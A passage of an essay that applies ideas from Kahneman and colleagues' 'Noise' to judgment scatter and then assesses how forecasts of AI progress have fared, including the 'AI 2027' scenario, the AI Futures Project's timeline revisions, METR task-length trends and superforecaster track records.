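These results show that people can think causally and use statistics correctly at the same time, which counts against a sharp opposition between the two. Whether people do so depends partly on how the numbers are presented. But in all these problems the experimenter supplies the base rate. Nobody gave the social worker an eviction rate or the MBA students a turnover rate for chief executives, and better wording can't help people use a number they never look for. Krynski and Tenenbaum's account also implies that some statistics will stay hard to use because they don't fit any causal model, and the scatter in a set of judgments is probably one of them.

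### Why nobody sees the noise

In chapter 17 of *Noise*, Kahneman and colleagues write, "Causally, noise is nowhere; statistically, it is everywhere." A bias or a motive can always explain a single bad judgment. If an underwriter quotes too much, perhaps she is still nervous about last year's losses, and if she quotes too little, perhaps she wants the client. Newell (2021), in *Daniel Kahneman on the Problem Thornier Than Cognitive Bias*, gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another, with no new information. Either verdict alone would look like ordinary work, and the noise appears only when someone compares the two.

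Companies rarely do this, because each case usually goes to one person. Chapter 2 describes an insurer that did, in an exercise called a noise audit. Its underwriters independently priced the same invented customers. The audit measured the difference between each pair of underwriters' premiums as a percentage of the pair's average. The executives expected about 10%, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $10,500. The median was 55%, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700. Claims adjusters at the company differed by 43%. At an asset management firm, 42 investors valuing the same stock differed by 41%.

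The error equation implies that this noise alone sets a minimum for the mean squared error, whatever the right premiums were. The errors do not cancel out across customers, because the company loses business when it charges one client too much and loses money when it charges another too little. One senior executive estimated the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that did not come from the audit. The 55% may overstate the scatter in daily work if underwriters normally consult each other on difficult files.

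Many professionals seem not to notice how much they disagree with one another. One experienced underwriter told the authors that as a newcomer she had discussed 75% of her cases with her supervisor, but that after a few years she no longer needed to. Her confidence had grown because her judgments agreed with her earlier ones, but nobody had checked whether they agreed with anyone else's. Organisations sometimes remove the evidence of disagreement. The psychologist Nathan Kuncel advised a school where the second reader of each application could see the first reader's ratings, and he suggested hiding them. The school replied that it used to do so, but had changed the system because there were so many disagreements.

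The 115 MBA students who judged Michael Gambardi had no such protection, and their estimates of his chance of lasting two years ran from 10% to 95%. A student at the low end might have reasoned that a domineering outsider soon exhausts his board's patience, and one at the high end that a man who has already rescued one company would settle in to run another. Either story would have satisfied a reader who saw only that one. But whatever the true probability is, at least one of the two extreme estimates misses it by more than 42 points. The range exaggerates the typical disagreement because it depends on the two most extreme estimates out of 115, so it cannot be compared directly with the insurer's 55%, which describes a typical pair.

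### Decisions that happen once

An audit needs several judgments of the same case, and some decisions seem to allow only one. Chapter 3 gives the example of President Obama's response to the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Many people wanted him to close the borders, but he sent 3,000 health workers and soldiers to West Africa instead. No other president faced that choice, so we have no other judgment to compare with his. Kahneman and colleagues still hold that such a decision is "a recurrent decision that happens only once" and that it contains noise, although we cannot measure it.

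*Noise* returns to its shooting range example. If we saw only the first shot from Team C, we could not tell that the team was noisy, but the shooter's hand would be just as unsteady. Obama might have chosen differently with other advisers, or if his advisers had presented the same facts in another order or in another mood. This is a reasonable inference, because irrelevant influences are known to affect recurrent decisions, and it would be odd if they disappeared whenever a problem was new.

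The authors may even concede too much when they say that the noise cannot be measured. A board appoints a chief executive only once, yet 115 people could judge Gambardi's prospects. A president could likewise ask ten advisers to write down separate estimates before they meet. Their estimates would show how much depended on which adviser happened to be in the room, though not how the president's own choice might have varied.

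The claim in *Noise* that "we know for sure that noise is there" is still open to objection. It treats the Ebola decision as one of a class, and which class that is is open to dispute. It also requires other decision makers who share the same goals and values, because a president who weighed the risks differently would be disagreeing rather than adding noise. The same objection applies when *Noise* calls the different national responses to COVID-19 clear evidence of noise. Countries also differed in the age of their populations, their hospitals, their laws and what their citizens would accept, so some of the variation was surely a sensible response to different problems.

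*Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's review of the book, argues that noise is supposed to obscure a true signal, but in many judgments there may not be one. People then disagree because nobody knows the answer, and pushing them to agree could lead them all to the same wrong answer. When errors in one direction are much worse than errors in the other, a spread of opinions may be safer than a consensus.

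For numerical forecasts, the authors have a good reply. The error equation also applies to the estimates a single forecaster might have made on one occasion, where it gives the expected squared error. Averaging four independent estimates with the same bias halves the noise, so the expected error falls even if nobody makes such a forecast again. This would apply to an estimate of how many people Ebola was going to infect, but not to a president's judgment of how many infections justify closing a border.

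## How confident forecasts about AI have fared

Nobody has yet seen an AI take over the work of improving AI, so people forecasting when that will happen have no earlier cases to count. They can write a dated scenario of how it might happen, or they can look for a class of cases that seems similar enough, such as earlier technologies or earlier forecasts about AI. People have used both methods for years, and the outcomes of some of their forecasts are now known.

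### A story with dates

The best-known story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario forecast, or a forecast written as a dated sequence of specific events. It came out in April 2025 and follows an invented company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents impress people in demonstrations but bungle real tasks. During 2027, AI goes from doing all the programming at the leading company to superintelligence. The developers slow down in one ending and race ahead in the other.

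The authors called their AI 2027 scenario "one of many possible futures" and compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go. A story has to pick one year, and in November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at one half, were somewhat later. The title therefore did not mean that they thought these events would probably happen by 2027. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, all earlier years 10% together, and each later year less than 20%, then 2027 is the most likely year, yet there is a 70% chance that the event comes later.

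In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 story with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

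The story's decisive year begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 0.65 times the story's pace, that period would instead run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75 times the pace, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, but to their credit they also published the mean over individual predictions, which was 75%, and the median, which was 84%. They also judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace. Hindsight is harder to rule out in that judgment, because they were deciding whether loose descriptions fitted a year they had already lived through. The numbers for 2025 mostly test whether existing trends continued. The story's boldest causal claim, that AI will speed up AI research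 enough to reach superintelligence within a year, concerns 2027.

### Moving the dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast several milestones that are easy to confuse. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is presumably harder to reach, because research involves more than programming.

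| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

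Before these revisions, the dates had moved later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from about 2027 to about 2030. AGI means roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. By early 2026 the group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when the story came out.

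In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecast for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Their main evidence came from METR, which measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete. With a revised measurement and new models, they estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

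That last reason is weaker than the others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise people who moved the other way and came to expect slow change after the model GPT-5 disappointed them. They question how reliable the evidence for someone's view of the whole trajectory was if one product could change it.

In November, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, a level that *AI 2027* places five months later. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Comparing this date with the "late 2029" forecast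 of a year earlier understates the change, because the new date is for a harder milestone.

A revised forecast can still fail, even if moving the date later and then earlier may make the forecasters look able to explain anything. The social worker who explained the Joneses' eviction took no such risk, because it had already happened. The group had its August forecasts on record, and reported that even under its most aggressive model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. People with hindsight bias do not usually volunteer how surprised they were. Revisions in both directions are also normal, because a forecaster who knew that the next revision would move the date earlier should already have made it.

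The group then looked for reasons its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Its explanations came after the fact and will count for more once someone has used them to predict something. METR's figure is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speedup near 1.3 would leave much less to explain.

### Five steps at 80%

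A story like *AI 2027* requires many things to go as described. Suppose it has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance. The chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

so the story will probably fail, even though every step in it will probably happen.

But the steps may not be independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that conditions in AI research give each step a 96% chance, and a 20% chance that they give each step only a 16% chance. Each step on its own still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all five rises to 0.8 × 0.96⁵ + 0.2 × 0.16⁵, or about 65%. This higher figure is possible only if 80% was the chance of each step on its own. If 80% was the chance of each step given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five is 33%, however closely the steps are connected.

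A better defence of *AI 2027* is that many paths could lead to superintelligence soon. Ten mutually exclusive paths with a 5% chance each would make that outcome 50% likely, so a critic who shows that the scenario's details are improbable has shown little about whether superintelligence will arrive soon. But the defence depends on those other paths, and a vivid account of one doesn't establish how many there are or how likely each is. The experiment in Istanbul showed how easily people can mistake a detailed story for a probable one.

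Sarma and colleagues report that proponents of detailed scenarios think they force critics to identify the steps they find implausible, while sceptics answer that a scenario can be implausible even when each step is plausible. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and the review recommends using AI forecasts in the same way. Even a scenario with a 5% chance of happening can be worth writing for that purpose, but its usefulness is not a reason to believe its dates.

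### Did the statistical side do better?

Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, are known for starting from base rates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared various groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and eighteen.

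Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had expected faster progress than most, but had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

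He attributes his errors to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. *Noise* recommends the same correction for predicting Julie's grades, which is to move the prediction towards the average when the evidence is weak. The correction went wrong here because the average came from years of slower progress.

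The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a similar pattern in a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four misses are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four.

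Forecasters do not underestimate every technology, since in the same tournament they were much too hopeful about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected if much of the error was noise, but even the median did not beat extending the trend. These results favor simple statistical thinking, though many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules.

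Forecasts made closer to the event did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey whose combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Which class does AI belong to?

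If AI is like earlier general-purpose technologies, its economic effects should appear slowly. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before manufacturing as a whole became more productive. But this comparison is little help in predicting when a given AI capability will exist.

For that question, Sarma and colleagues describe a method that Tom Davidson proposed in 2021, which treats the history of AI as a series of failed attempts. In its simplest form, after n failures the chance that at least one of the next k attempts succeeds is

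k / (n + k + 1)

If we count every year since 1956 as an attempt, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. Suppose we instead count each tenfold increase in computing power as an attempt, and there have been 20 so far. If computing power for training grows fourfold a year, the next decade brings about six more, and the chance is 6/27, or 22%. Davidson's fuller versions give central dates from the 2030s to mid-century.

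Past predictions about AI form another reference class. Researchers who collected them found, in a small dataset, that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. A forecaster who starts from those predictions will distrust any near date, but one who starts from the forecasts that Todd and the institute scored will suspect that current dates are too late.

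Trends in task length give earlier dates. In May 2026, METR found that the best model it had tested could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% success. Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder is one working year, or about 2,000 hours, which is a little over nine doublings away. METR found that the length of tasks AI completes half the time doubled every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, models would meet the requirement in late 2031. If the length doubled every four months, they would meet it in mid-2029. People who expect the doublings to speed up get even earlier dates.

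It is debatable whether the trend in task length is an outside view. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo complained that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. People also used it for deferring to experts, or for dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction, and so benefited from the good reputation of a method they were not using. He asked them to name their method instead. One reader objected that the inside and outside labels still separate looking at mechanisms from looking at patterns, which is close to the distinction in *Noise* between causal and statistical thinking. Both points apply to the trend in task length. It is statistical in the reader's broader sense, but it is one series rather than a class of completed cases, and deciding that it measures what matters requires a causal argument.

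There may be no usable reference class for the most extreme outcome, human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and argue that none of them helps us predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Track records do not settle who is right, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these figures. But their argument undermines low estimates as much as high ones, so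 it cannot show that the risk is small.

### Same question, different answers

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. This range of dates describes uncertainty within a forecast rather than noise.

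Noise can be large even among close colleagues. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives three separate forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive. The three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, and their medians were within about two years of each other. But Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

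The institute's panel had also disagreed widely in 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. If AI does solve one by then, the squared error will be 0.04 for a forecast of 81% and 0.49 for a forecast of 30%. A single event cannot show which experts were better judges, but the answer anyone got from consulting just one of them would have depended heavily on which one.

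Wording can matter even more than the choice of expert. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) questioned 2,778 AI researchers and randomly varied the phrasing of some questions. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for when all occupations could be fully automated. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be hardly any later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing a question while keeping the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

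### Rapid takeoff and slow diffusion

In one causal story, that of rapid takeoff, AI that can do AI research builds better AI, and years of progress happen in months. In another, that of ordinary diffusion, AI spreads as electricity did, only as fast as organisations, laws and infrastructure can change. Much of the present evidence fits either story.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This is evidence against forecasts of very slow adoption, although asking a chatbot for help is a smaller change than rebuilding a business around it. The report also finds productivity gains in narrow tasks but only early, mixed evidence of gains across whole economies, which is what people who thought AI would spread like earlier technologies expected. But electricity also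 had little measurable effect on productivity for decades before it transformed factories, so the delay does not show that AI's eventual effect will be small.

Similarly, companies that automate more of their AI research may be at the start of a takeoff, or they may need the extra help just to keep up their current pace. The difference is whether progress accelerates, which the people doing the work may judge poorly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's November estimate is more direct evidence because it concerns the pace of progress, but it covers one company and rests partly on a guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

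Both stories can also be true for a while, if AI progresses rapidly inside laboratories while the world outside changes slowly. But one can be proved wrong sooner than the other. If a leading company still prefers its human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast will have been wrong. A forecast that AI will transform the economy only in the 2040s has no such early deadline, although a sharp rise in productivity before 2030 would count heavily against it.
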